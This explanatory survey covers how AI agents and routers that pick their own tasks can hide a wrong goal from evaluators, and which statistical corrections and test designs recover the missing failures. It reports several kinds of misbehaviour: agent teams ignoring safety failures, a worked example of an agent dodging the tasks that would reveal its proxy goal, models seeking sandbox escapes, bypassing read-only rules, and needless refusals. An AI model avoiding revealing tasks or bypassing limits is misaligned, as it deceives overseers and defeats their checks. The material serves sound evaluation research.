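DeLM also makes it harder for an agent to avoid a task by leaving it to others. Each agent submits its own complete solution and has instructions to check it against the original task. If one agent claims a part and stops before finishing it, another agent that needs the part builds it.

The shared record of failures could still spread one agent's mistake to the whole team. In DeLM, an agent can record that an approach failed so that others can skip it, which saves time if the approach is a dead end. But if the first agent failed because it had misunderstood the goal, the others might drop an approach that would have worked for them. DeLM asks agents to state the evidence for each failure and the conditions under which it applies. This should reduce the risk, but Mao and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

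### The check that no agent owns

A coordinator can prevent agents from avoiding the tasks on its list, but the list itself may leave out the most revealing task. Srinivasan and colleagues show how this can happen, building on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Across the 12 tasks in that paper, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but were less aligned.

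In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The budget allowed treatment for at most 14 patients, so a program that stayed within it could catch at most half the cases. Agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which to prioritize.

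A single agent generally put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight coders running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a team's good result on one task doesn't show that it will do well on another.

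The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder had a module to write, and agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on patient data and find out that it missed too many cases. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that changes other agents' work on its own initiative can also cause harm.

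Running the whole program resembles a distinguishing task. A coder whose only goal is to finish its module may write much the same code as one whose goal is to keep patients safe. Their behaviour differs when the finished program misses patients because of a fault in someone else's part. This is only an analogy, but the experiment shows that a team can leave a revealing check undone even though no agent chose its own task.

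Reviews by other agents didn't close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably work either. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, a coder whose job was to check the whole program and who had the authority to change any part of it.

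### How an agent loses the tasks it fails

Some teams let agents hand tasks on when they expect to fail. In *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026), an agent estimates its confidence before each task:

confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate

The stated confidence is the agent's own rating of its chances, and the success rate covers its earlier tasks of the same type. If the result is below a threshold of 0.5, the other agents make the same estimate and the most confident one gets the task. If none reaches 0.5, all the agents solve the task and vote. If the first agent's stated confidence and success rate differ by more than 0.3, its threshold also rises by a fifth of the difference.

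After each task, the system updates the record of the agent that did it:

new success rate = old success rate + 0.1 × (result − old success rate)

The result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that hands a task to another agent gets no update, so its low success rate does not change.

Under these rules, an agent with a proxy goal could get a good record. Suppose it is offered 1,000 tasks, and every tenth one is a distinguishing task that it would fail. The system treats distinguishing tasks as a separate type, and the agent starts with a success rate of 0.8 on them. It always states a confidence of 0.9, while the other agents pursue the intended goal and are more confident.

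Each failure multiplies the agent's success rate on these tasks by 0.9. After 11 failures, the rate is 0.25, which gives a confidence of 0.64, just above the raised threshold of 0.63. After the twelfth, the rate is 0.23 and the confidence falls just below the threshold. The agent then passes on the remaining 88 distinguishing tasks.

The agent fails 12 of the 912 tasks it does, or 1.3%, compared with 10% if it had done every task. All 12 failures are among the first 120 tasks on offer, and the agent then passes 792 in a row. Its goal is the same as before, though, because the system has changed only who gets which task. If the developers later corrected the goal, the agent would keep handing over the same tasks unless it also stated a higher confidence.

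If the agent's error passes the check, however, each distinguishing task counts as a success, and the agent keeps the work.

| | Check catches the error | Check misses the error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stored success rate after 12 distinguishing tasks | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Distinguishing tasks the agent does | 12 | 100 |
| Failures on record | 12 | 0 |
| Failures by the standard of the intended goal | 12 | 100 |

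When the check works, the team benefits, because agents with the right goal do the other 88 tasks. The danger is that someone later relies on the first agent's record, for example to let it work alone. When the check fails, the team gets 100 bad results and a record that makes the agent look suited to more of the same work. In Wang and Shu's experiment, the check compared answers with a known solution or, for open-ended tasks, used GPT-4 to judge them. If the judge scores pleasing answers highly, an agent that has learned to please people could keep getting work.

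The example depends on two assumptions that often won't hold. One is that the system tracks success on distinguishing tasks separately. MetaCogAgent keeps success rates only for broad types of task, such as coding or mathematics. If a tenth of the coding tasks were distinguishing, the agent's success rate for coding would stay near 0.9, so it would keep all the coding work and continue to fail the distinguishing tasks visibly. A system with narrower task types would match tasks to agents better, but it could also remove more evidence of a wrong goal from an agent's record.

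The second assumption is that the other agents have the right goal. Wang and Shu's three agents were all GPT-4 with different instructions. If the wrong goal came from the model, all three might share it. Handing over a task would then move the failure to another agent's record, but the team's record would still show it.

### Routers that see one result per request

A learned router, which chooses among whole models rather than agents in a team, has the same problem. Wei and colleagues point out that a router in use receives the score and cost only of the model it chose, so nothing shows whether another model would have done better. Many earlier routers were trained on every model's answer to every request, which is usually impossible with real incoming requests.

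During training, the router picks models at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes tries an option that looks worse. In use, it always picks the model with the highest probability. If a model failed on a recognisable kind of request during training, the router may never send it that kind again. Those failures would then appear only in the training logs.

Whether this happens depends on which differences between questions the router can detect before a model answers them. A question about a rejected novel may look different from one about a crashing program, so a router could learn to send them to different models. But the wording of a multiple-choice question usually doesn't show whether the correct answer is A or C, so a router couldn't steer only the C questions away from a model that always chooses A. Because that model would often fail at multiple choice,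 the router would probably send the whole category elsewhere.

A router can keep using a model that often fails if the model is cheap enough. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial router that gives quality a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.4 by default. Suppose one model passes 70% of the tasks in a category at a cost of 0.1 on the router's scale, and another passes all of them at a cost of 1. Leaving aside speed and other penalties, the first scores 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.66 and the second 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The router therefore picks the cheaper model, and that model's failures keep appearing in the record.

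Bao and colleagues also tested how far a router narrows its choices when it learns from one result at a time. One version used only about two of the ten available models and sent 73% of requests to one of them. Three others, which explored in different ways, used all ten. So a router that learns from partial results can keep using all its models, depending on how it explores. OrcaRouter can also run with learning and exploration switched off, and then a model that is no longer chosen for a category of requests can't regain it.

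In this system, an operator decides what counts as quality, which can be measured by an automatic check, another model's judgement or user feedback. If users reward comforting falsehoods, the router will tend to send questions with unwelcome answers to the model that tells such falsehoods. That model would then get the tasks on which its wrong goal makes it behave differently from a model with the right goal, but the scores would not show a problem. The next section covers how to correct a router's records for the results it never saw.

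### When handing a task over is the right choice

Dividing work by ability usually makes sense, and most of the tasks an agent passes on would reveal nothing about its goal. MetaCogAgent's agents passed on 218 of 700 tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones and 41.5% of the hard ones. Together, the agents got 79% of the hard tasks right, compared with 58% for a single GPT-4. Wei and colleagues' router scored slightly higher on average than the largest model it could choose, at about a seventh of the cost. Forcing every agent to do every kind of task would give up these benefits.

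Sometimes no agent should complete the task. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested whether an agent can recognise such cases without refusing work it could do. They took tasks that an agent could complete and made blocked versions that it could not. A blocked version might ask the agent to recover eleven lost records when only five ever existed. The agent should stop and explain the problem in the blocked version, but recover the records in the original.

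To get full credit on a blocked task, an agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. Before any improvements, an agent running GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked terminal tasks but met all four requirements in only 26, so it often recognised that a task was impossible without responding correctly.

The researchers also required that the agent itself make the decision. In one test, the software around the agent abandoned tasks automatically. Without this requirement, the agent would have earned credit on 53 of the 64 tasks, even though it had made none of the decisions. The same distinction matters in a team, where the router's rules, rather than the agent's own actions, may move a task to another agent.

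Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software for the agent, leaving the model unchanged. One search rewarded only correct handling of blocked tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the resulting agent handled 8 of 32 blocked tasks correctly, no more than before, and solved 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. A second search also rewarded solving feasible tasks. That agent refused no feasible tasks, solved 19 of them and handled 10 blocked tasks correctly. Each result comes from a single attempt per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 may be chance. The drop from 19 to 9 is clearer evidence against judging an agent only by how well it declines tasks.

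The paired design could help separate warranted deferral from avoidance. An agent's refusal was warranted if it declines the blocked version for the right reason and completes the feasible one, but if it declines both, it is responding to something other than the obstacle. To look for a hidden goal, researchers could build these pairs from distinguishing tasks and compare them with pairs of equally hard ordinary tasks. An agent that refuses feasible tasks only in the distinguishing pairs would be avoiding the cases that could reveal its goal.

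In a team, an agent may be right to hand over a feasible task that another agent would do better. Chen and colleagues define feasibility by the task and its environment, regardless of the agent's ability, so their scoring would count such a handover as a mistake. Researchers would also need to know how well each agent does the task when required to, and what it does when it fails, because a success rate alone can't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill.

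## What can be inferred from a record of self-chosen tasks?

A log of a router's or an agent's work contains results only for attempted tasks. Banks and courts have similar gaps in their records, and statisticians have worked out how much an evaluator can learn from such incomplete data. An evaluator can estimate the true failure rate under some conditions, but can only find a range that contains it under weaker ones.

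### Loans that nobody made

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. The data came from human loan officers, so it showed whether an applicant repaid only if an officer had approved the loan. The company could therefore check cases where the model would have rejected an application that an officer approved, but not cases where the model would have approved one that an officer rejected.

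A record of self-chosen tasks has the *selective labels problem*, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. Bail is the standard example, because a court finds out whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if a judge releases them.

| Setting | Selector | Known outcome | Missing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Loan officer | Whether approved borrowers repay | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
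| Bail | Judge | How released defendants behave | How detained defendants would have behaved |
| AI tasks | Router, coordinator or the system itself | Results of attempted tasks | Results the system would have had on declined tasks |

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on known outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. Documents that regulators require, such as those required under the EU's AI Act, could then leave out the outcomes most relevant to policy.

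Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, apply the idea to AI systems that may decline to answer. They define a system's *counterfactual score* as the average score it would get if it had to answer everything. In one of their simulations, two classifiers got 86% and 81% right on the inputs they chose to answer, and would have got 86% and 74% right on all inputs. In the first section's 1,000-task example, the system's recorded success rate is 98.9% and its counterfactual score is 90%.

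### Counting each failure more than once

The usual correction is *inverse probability weighting*. If a system attempts a certain kind of task 9% of the time, each attempt on record stands for about 11 tasks on offer. The evaluator therefore divides each result by its selection probability:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ yᵢ ÷ pᵢ

N is the number of tasks offered, and the sum runs over those attempted. For each attempted task, yᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it passed, and pᵢ is the probability that it was selected.

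In the example, the system attempted 9 of the 100 distinguishing tasks and failed them all. Each failure has a weight of 1/0.09, so the nine together count as 100 failures, or 10% of the 1,000 tasks. The evaluator needs to know only how likely the system was to attempt each task on record, not which tasks are distinguishing or what goal the system has learned.

The estimate is exact here because the record happens to contain the expected number of failures. It could easily have contained 6 or 12 by chance, which would give estimates of 67 or 133. Smaller probabilities make the estimate less stable. If the system attempted each distinguishing task with a probability of 1%, there would be a 37% chance of recording no failures (0.99^100), and a single failure would give an estimate of 100.

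Choe and colleagues reduce this noise with a *doubly robust* estimate. It predicts the score on every input from the input's features, then uses weighted results to correct the predictions. In their simulation, 95% confidence intervals based on prediction alone missed the true difference between the two classifiers 91% of the time, even with the most flexible models. Intervals based on weighting alone missed it 3% of the time. The doubly robust intervals missed it 5% of the time but were half as wide. With simple linear models that fitted neither the scores nor the choices, however, the doubly robust intervals always missed the true difference.

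### When weighting fails

Weighting has two requirements: the evaluator must know the selection probabilities, and none of them may be zero.

A router that picks models at random can log the probability of each choice, then weight each result by the inverse of that probability. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a router that does this with a minimum probability of 0.05, so no result counts more than 20 times. If the minimum applies only to the calculation, it introduces an error, because a failure that followed a choice with a true probability of 1% should count 100 times. If it applies to the router's actual choices, the router makes its rare choices more often.

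An agent that chooses its own tasks usually leaves no log of how likely it was to attempt each one. The evaluator then has to estimate these probabilities by comparing attempted tasks with declined ones, and the estimates can be wrong if the choice depends on something missing from the record. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the system attempted 819 of 1,000 tasks, and so gives every task a probability of 0.819. The estimated failure rate is then 1.1%, the same as without any correction.

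A partly informative record helps the evaluator only a little. Suppose 200 of the tasks are long, including all 100 distinguishing ones, and the evaluator can see each task's length. The system attempts 99 of the long tasks, so the evaluator estimates that each long task had a 0.495 probability of being attempted. Weighting each of the nine failures by the inverse of that probability makes them count as about 18, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8% instead of the true rate of 10%.

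Choe and colleagues argue that their classifiers meet this requirement on fresh test data, because a classifier can't see the right answer when it decides whether to abstain. The argument is weaker for an agent that can start a task, notice that it is going badly and drop it, since its choice then depends partly on the result. In METR's study of software developers, some were similarly less likely to finish tasks they had submitted if those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way.

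The second requirement fails if the system never attempts a distinguishing task. The record then contains no failures to weight, and the estimate is zero. An evaluator may still be able to detect the problem, because the weights of all attempted tasks, including passes, should add up to roughly the number of tasks offered. In the original example, the total is 810 ÷ 0.9 + 9 ÷ 0.09 = 1,000. Without the nine distinguishing attempts, it is only 900, so an evaluator who knows the correct probabilities for the other attempts can tell that about 100 of the tasks offered were of a kind that does not appear in the record.

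De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, think the second requirement rarely holds when experts make the decisions. For example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may not be eligible for bail, so there would be no data on what they do after release. They suggest trusting the experts where they almost always reject a case, and filling in the outcome the experts predicted. For AI, this would mean counting a task as a failure if the system almost never attempts it. That happens to be right for the distinguishing tasks in the example, but it would be wrong for tasks the system could do well but leaves to a faster colleague.

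Predicting the results of unattempted tasks from the attempted ones worked in one of Choe and colleagues' image-recognition tests, even though the classifiers always abstained below a fixed level of confidence. But a system with a proxy goal passes every ordinary task. If it attempts only those, this method would wrongly predict that it also passes the tasks that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

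### Bounds

When weighting isn't possible, an evaluator can still work out the lowest and highest failure rates that fit the record. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the formal study of such *bounds* began with a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. The lower bound assumes that the system would have passed every task it declined, and the upper bound that it would have failed them all:

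share attempted and failed ≤ true failure rate ≤ share attempted and failed + share declined

*Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) gives the same calculation for a survey that records incomes only for people with jobs. If 40% of the population work and earn more than some threshold, and 20% don't work, then between 40% and 60% have an income above the threshold.

The system in the 1,000-task example failed 9 tasks and declined 181, so its true failure rate lies between 9 ÷ 1,000 (0.9%) and 190 ÷ 1,000 (19%). This range requires no assumption about how the system chose its tasks. It includes the true 10%, but also the misleading 1.1%, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. Calculating the range also requires a count of the declined tasks, which METR didn't have because the developers never submitted the tasks they held back.

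An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that declined tasks aren't too different from attempted ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to vary that assumption and find the point at which a conclusion no longer holds. The researchers used loan applications to an Australian bank to examine how much hidden differences would have to matter before an apparent gap between income groups in a credit score's accuracy disappeared.

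Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the example system's overall failure rate is below 5%. The system fails 1.1% of the tasks it attempts. For the overall rate to reach 5%, it would have to fail about 23% of the tasks it declined if it attempted them. It would actually fail 91 of those 181 tasks, or 50%, so an evaluator who dismissed such a large difference as unlikely would be wrong. A proxy goal can make declined tasks very different from attempted ones, which makes it especially risky here to assume that the two failure rates are close.

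### Comparing several selectors

A strict judge might detain a defendant whom a lenient one would release. If courts assign cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so evaluators can combine the judges' records. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) calculates bounds from each judge's cases and keeps only the values that satisfy every judge's bounds.

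They applied this to about 311,000 cases of Black defendants in New York City. Judges released 69.7% of them, and 22.9% of all the defendants were released and then missed a court date or were arrested again before trial. If judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 22.9% to 53.2%, based on these totals alone. Combining the judges' separate records narrowed the range to 32.3% to 43.5%, or 29.2% to 49.1% after allowing for sampling error.

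The same method could work for AI if several selectors passed tasks to the same system. In the table, selector A makes the same choices as in the 1,000-task example, and selector B sends the system fewer ordinary tasks but many more distinguishing ones.

| Selector | Ordinary tasks attempted | Distinguishing tasks attempted | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 19% |
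| B | 60% | 80% | 8% | 46% |
| A and B combined | | | 8% | 19% |

B's record alone leaves a wide range of possible failure rates, but it contains enough failures to rule out a rate below 8%. A's record contains enough passes to rule out a rate above 19%. D'Amour describes an evaluator who combines the records of two lending policies in the same way, taking the known defaults from one and the known repayments from the other.

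The improvement depends on the selectors avoiding different kinds of task. If B attempted 95% of ordinary tasks and 5% of distinguishing ones, the combined range would be 0.9% to 14.5%, and a failure rate near 1% would still be possible. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid the same kinds of question, so selectors built from similar models may well avoid the same tasks.

The selectors must also affect the results only by deciding which tasks the system attempts. Kolesár and colleagues note that this assumption fails if judges also set fees or conditions that change how defendants behave. A coordinator that adds hints or splits a task into steps would cause the same problem. So would letting several models choose their own tasks, because the models fail at different rates.

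With a further assumption, an evaluator can get a single number instead of a range. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general formula. For two selectors, it comes down to

failure rate = difference in share attempted and failed ÷ difference in share attempted

This works, for example, if hidden features of a task raise or lower every selector's probability of attempting it by the same amount. Suppose a third selector attempts five percentage points more of each kind of task than A does. It attempts 86.9% of all tasks, compared with A's 81.9%, and attempts and fails 1.4%, compared with A's 0.9%. The formula gives 0.5 ÷ 5, which is the correct 10%. But A and B respond to distinguishing tasks in opposite ways, so for them the formula gives 7.1 ÷ (−19.9), or about −36%, which is impossible.

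Chen and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real cases. They tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some outcomes based on the choices of ten simulated loan officers. When a factor missing from the data influenced those choices, weighting by the recorded features did little better than ignoring the selection. Training a classifier on the bounds worked better than training it on the exact formula, even in a version of the test where the formula's assumption held. The researchers suspect the ratio is hard to estimate reliably.

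Even records from many selectors may reveal nothing about the effects of a change in policy. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota under which the strictest 90% of New York judges would release as many defendants as the most lenient 10%. Without further assumptions, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the additional people released might miss court or be arrested again, because judges could fill the quota with people whom no judge had released before. Past records would be equally uninformative if designers simply told an AI system to accept more tasks.

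*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can reveal which of two selectors makes better choices without relying on bounds, even though many outcomes remain unknown. In its study of cash bail, giving judges a computer's risk assessment didn't make their decisions more accurate.

For AI tasks, a selector makes a mistake when it attempts a task that the system fails or declines one that the system would have passed. Selector A makes mistakes on 9.9% of tasks and selector B on 44%. The evaluator can't observe either figure, but can calculate the difference from the recorded failures and passes as (8 − 0.9) + (81 − 54) = 34.1 percentage points. By this measure, A is by far the better selector. But A's record also hides the wrong goal, because the measure counts skipping tasks that the system would fail as good judgement.

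### When past choices produce the next data

So far, the selection probabilities have stayed fixed, but they can also change with the results. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to areas with high recorded crime, then adds the crimes they find there to its data.

In the model, an urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

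If both areas have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the results of the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

If the rates differ at all, the officer ends up going only to the area with more crime. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B's fair share of the police would be 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%. From an even start, 52.4% of new balls are B's. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it also gets more visits, and its share of new balls rises to 54.8%. B's higher crime rate keeps adding to a share that already reflects it, so B's share approaches 100%.

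Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Based on those estimates, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of police visits when paired with the second-highest area, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen one. In both simulations, its share of visits went to 100%. Giving half the weight to crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

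The remedy is to discard more of the records from places that the police visit more. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. In general, if A's share of visits is x and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the software adds balls at these rates:

A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)  and  B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

The visit shares cancel out, so the balls accumulate in the ratio of the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a version of inverse probability weighting that drops records instead of reweighting them.

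With this change, the simulated urns settled near the correct shares. The researchers also filtered the data going into a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without altering the program. Its unfiltered predictions had varied wildly over 300 simulated years and missed the correct shares. The filter kept them around those shares, though they were still noisy.

These results assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are often skewed and that their remedy might fail as a result.

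### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The closest parallel is the inspection of AI systems. Suppose a company sends its inspectors wherever they found failures before, and two kinds of task have failure rates of 10% and 11%. In the urn model, the inspectors would end up checking only the kind with the 11% rate. The remedy also works well here, because the company sets the inspection rates and so knows them.

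It applies less well to a learner that returns to whatever it succeeds at. If each success adds a ball, the learner from the second section's 1,000-round example, starting with one ball of each kind, would attempt only about seven distinguishing tasks. Filtering the record wouldn't change that preference, because the learner's true success rate on those tasks is zero. Designers can learn from a corrected record how often the system fails, but the system's goal changes only if they use that information to retrain it.

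The urn model also treats crime rates as fixed, but an AI system may improve with practice or behave differently when it detects a test. Even correctly weighted results may then not describe what the system would do on the tasks it declined.

Finally, residents can report a crime in an area that no officer visits, but users can't report a failure on a task that the system never attempted, only that the system turned it down. Collecting those reports would at least help the evaluator count the declined tasks, which the bounds require.

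## Which evaluation designs take the choice away, and what do they still miss?

If someone other than the system chooses which tasks it attempts, an evaluator doesn't have to make inferences from an incomplete record. Several designs do this, and each leaves gaps that another can partly fill. No known study has tried any of them on a system that had a known proxy goal and had been choosing its own tasks, so the examples here are calculations unless they come from a named experiment.

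### Random draws from a fixed list

In the simplest design, the evaluator fixes a list of tasks before seeing any results, draws tasks from it at random, requires the system to respond to each one, and counts every result. No system, router or user can then keep a kind of task out of the results. In the first section's 1,000-task example, the expected failure rate would be the true 10% instead of the recorded 1.1%.

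The cost depends on how rare the distinguishing tasks are. If they make up a share p of a long list, the chance that n draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

Agent tests can be expensive because each task may take many steps. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, at $225, or $0.45 per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median of $3.26 per task for a 50-task version of the benchmark, run with a different group of agents.

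| Share of distinguishing tasks | Random tasks needed | Cost at $0.45 each | Cost at $3.26 each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | $13 | $95 |
| 1% | 299 | $135 | $975 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1,348 | $9,764 |

An evaluator who never draws the same task twice needs fewer draws from a short list. With 10 distinguishing tasks in a list of 1,000, 258 draws are enough. But all these numbers hold only if the system fails every distinguishing task and somebody notices. If it fails only half of them, the evaluator needs 598 draws instead of 299.

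If the system passes all 299 tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on the list is below 1%. That may not be reassuring if the system handles a million tasks a day, since a 0.9% failure rate would mean 9,000 daily failures.

Spreading a sample across different kinds of task can help it include rare ones. One method that Asgari and colleagues tested sorts tasks into categories by features such as source, length and whether they include an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, this gives 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. A sample of 100 therefore includes all 30 of those unusual tasks, while a random sample of the same size would include about six.

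This method also estimated the overall success rate on that benchmark more accurately than random draws did, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points compared with 3.3. On a set of programming-competition problems, however, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random draws. No way of drawing tasks from a list can reveal a distinguishing task that the list leaves out.

### Counting what the system turns down

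When the evaluator can't assign the tasks, for instance because customers bring them, it can still report declined tasks beside failures. This requires a log of every task on offer and what became of it. For the system in the 1,000-task example, the report would show 810 passes, 9 failures and 181 declined tasks. Readers could then see that the 1.1% failure rate leaves out almost a fifth of the work, and they could calculate bounds. The log is easy to keep, but it doesn't show how the system would have done on the 181 declined tasks.

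A system that declines fewer tasks isn't necessarily better, because some requests are harmful and others are impossible. Chen and colleagues built three kinds of blocked tasks for their study of warranted refusals. Some lacked something the agent needed, some had conflicting or vague requirements, and some had an obstacle that appeared only after the agent had started. In the last kind, the agent is right to begin and then stop, so the log should separate tasks the system never started from tasks it dropped.

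Forbidding refusals could also cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that when a task is impossible inside a sandbox (an isolated computer used for testing), models sometimes look for a way out. A better rule lets the system refuse any task if it gives a reason, which a person or a separate program then checks. Only unjustified refusals count against the system.

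Even a careful count of refusals can miss a loss of quality. Chen and colleagues optimised one version of an agent only for blocked tasks and another for both blocked and feasible tasks. On feasible terminal tasks, the first version needlessly gave up 4.4% of the time and succeeded 55.6% of the time, while the second gave up 0.7% of the time and succeeded 63.7% of the time. The 3.7-point difference in needless refusals can explain at most about half of the 8.1-point difference in success.

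### Surprise tests on avoided tasks

The evaluator can also use a log of declined tasks to choose what to test. The evaluator can pick some of those tasks at random and assign them to the system later as ordinary work, without announcing a test or letting the system pass them to another agent.

In the 1,000-task example, the system would fail 91 of the 181 tasks it declined. Five random draws from those 181 have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. A 95% chance of finding one would take 29 draws from the full list or 272 from the system's own record. In the potion experiment, GPT-5's failure rate rose from 13% to 78% when the game assigned the potions.

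The evaluator can also use the sample to estimate the overall failure rate. If the system fails 10 of the 20 sampled tasks, the evaluator can assume that it would fail about half of all 181 declined tasks, add the 9 failures already on record, and get a rate of about 10%. A sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error, but the method doesn't require knowing why the system declined the tasks.

Testing an agent on the tasks it avoided requires a record of them, which METR didn't have for the tasks that developers held back. Failures on avoided tasks are also hard to interpret. An agent may have handed a task to a colleague because it lacked the skill, and failing that task would confirm that the agent was right to pass it on rather than reveal a wrong goal.

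### Pairs that differ in one respect

An evaluator can separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill by using pairs of tasks that are as similar as possible, except that the proxy and intended goals conflict in only one of them. For the models that learned to choose option A, a pair could be the same mathematics question with the correct answer listed as A in one version and as C in the other. The evaluator gives the system the two versions in separate sessions and in random order. Topic, length and difficulty are the same in both, so they can't explain why the system passes one version and fails the other.

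A few pairs can be enough to show that the conflict affects the result. If it made no difference, then in a pair with one pass and one failure, the failure would be equally likely to occur in either version. The chance that all eight of eight such pairs would have the failure in the version with the conflict is 1 in 256.

Lim and Neo (2026) ran a comparison of this kind with three coding models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. In the first version, a model had to change a file that was set to read-only. The models got around the setting in 87% to 94% of sessions. They may have thought the setting was broken, so this result alone doesn't show whether they would ignore a deliberate restriction.

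In the second version, the project's instructions also included a rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any session, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100. Adding the rule therefore separated two explanations that the first version left open, although it did this by removing an ambiguity instead of creating a conflict between goals.

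The main weakness of pairs is that the evaluator has to guess what the proxy might be. An evaluator who suspects that a CoinRun agent is heading right would move the coin, but one who suspects that it avoids red would change the colours and not learn whether the agent pursues the coin. The change may also make the task harder. If the evaluator moves the coin to a ledge that requires a difficult jump, they need to see whether the agent tries the jump or runs past.

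### Why a separate search is worth adding

Drawing tasks at random doesn't require guessing the proxy, but it becomes impractical when tasks that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are very rare. A separate party can instead look for failures on purpose. This could be another team, an outside organisation or an AI model instructed to find problems.

Suppose distinguishing tasks make up 0.1% of the list, but 20% of the tasks a skilled searcher chooses are distinguishing. The searcher then needs 14 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one, while random sampling needs 2,995. If the system fails every distinguishing task and passes the rest, it will fail about 20% of the searcher's tasks. Its true failure rate on the list is 0.1%, and the difference is due only to the searcher's skill.

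A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. After 2,995 random tasks without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An unsuccessful search of the same size doesn't support that conclusion, unless the evaluator picked tasks at random with known, unequal probabilities and can correct for the choice by weighting the results. Evaluators therefore need both random tests and searches, and should report the results separately.

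### Choosing tests on a budget

When evaluators can't afford to run a whole benchmark, the best subset of tasks depends on what they want to learn. To compare agents, Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The reasoning uses the same formula as the learnability rule for curricula, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Tasks that half the agents pass are the most useful for ranking them, and tasks that all or none of them pass don't help.

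The rule worked well for that purpose. Across eight benchmarks, it typically removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The agents' ranking on the remaining tasks correlated with their ranking on the full benchmark at an average of 0.94, and never below 0.87 in the main comparison.

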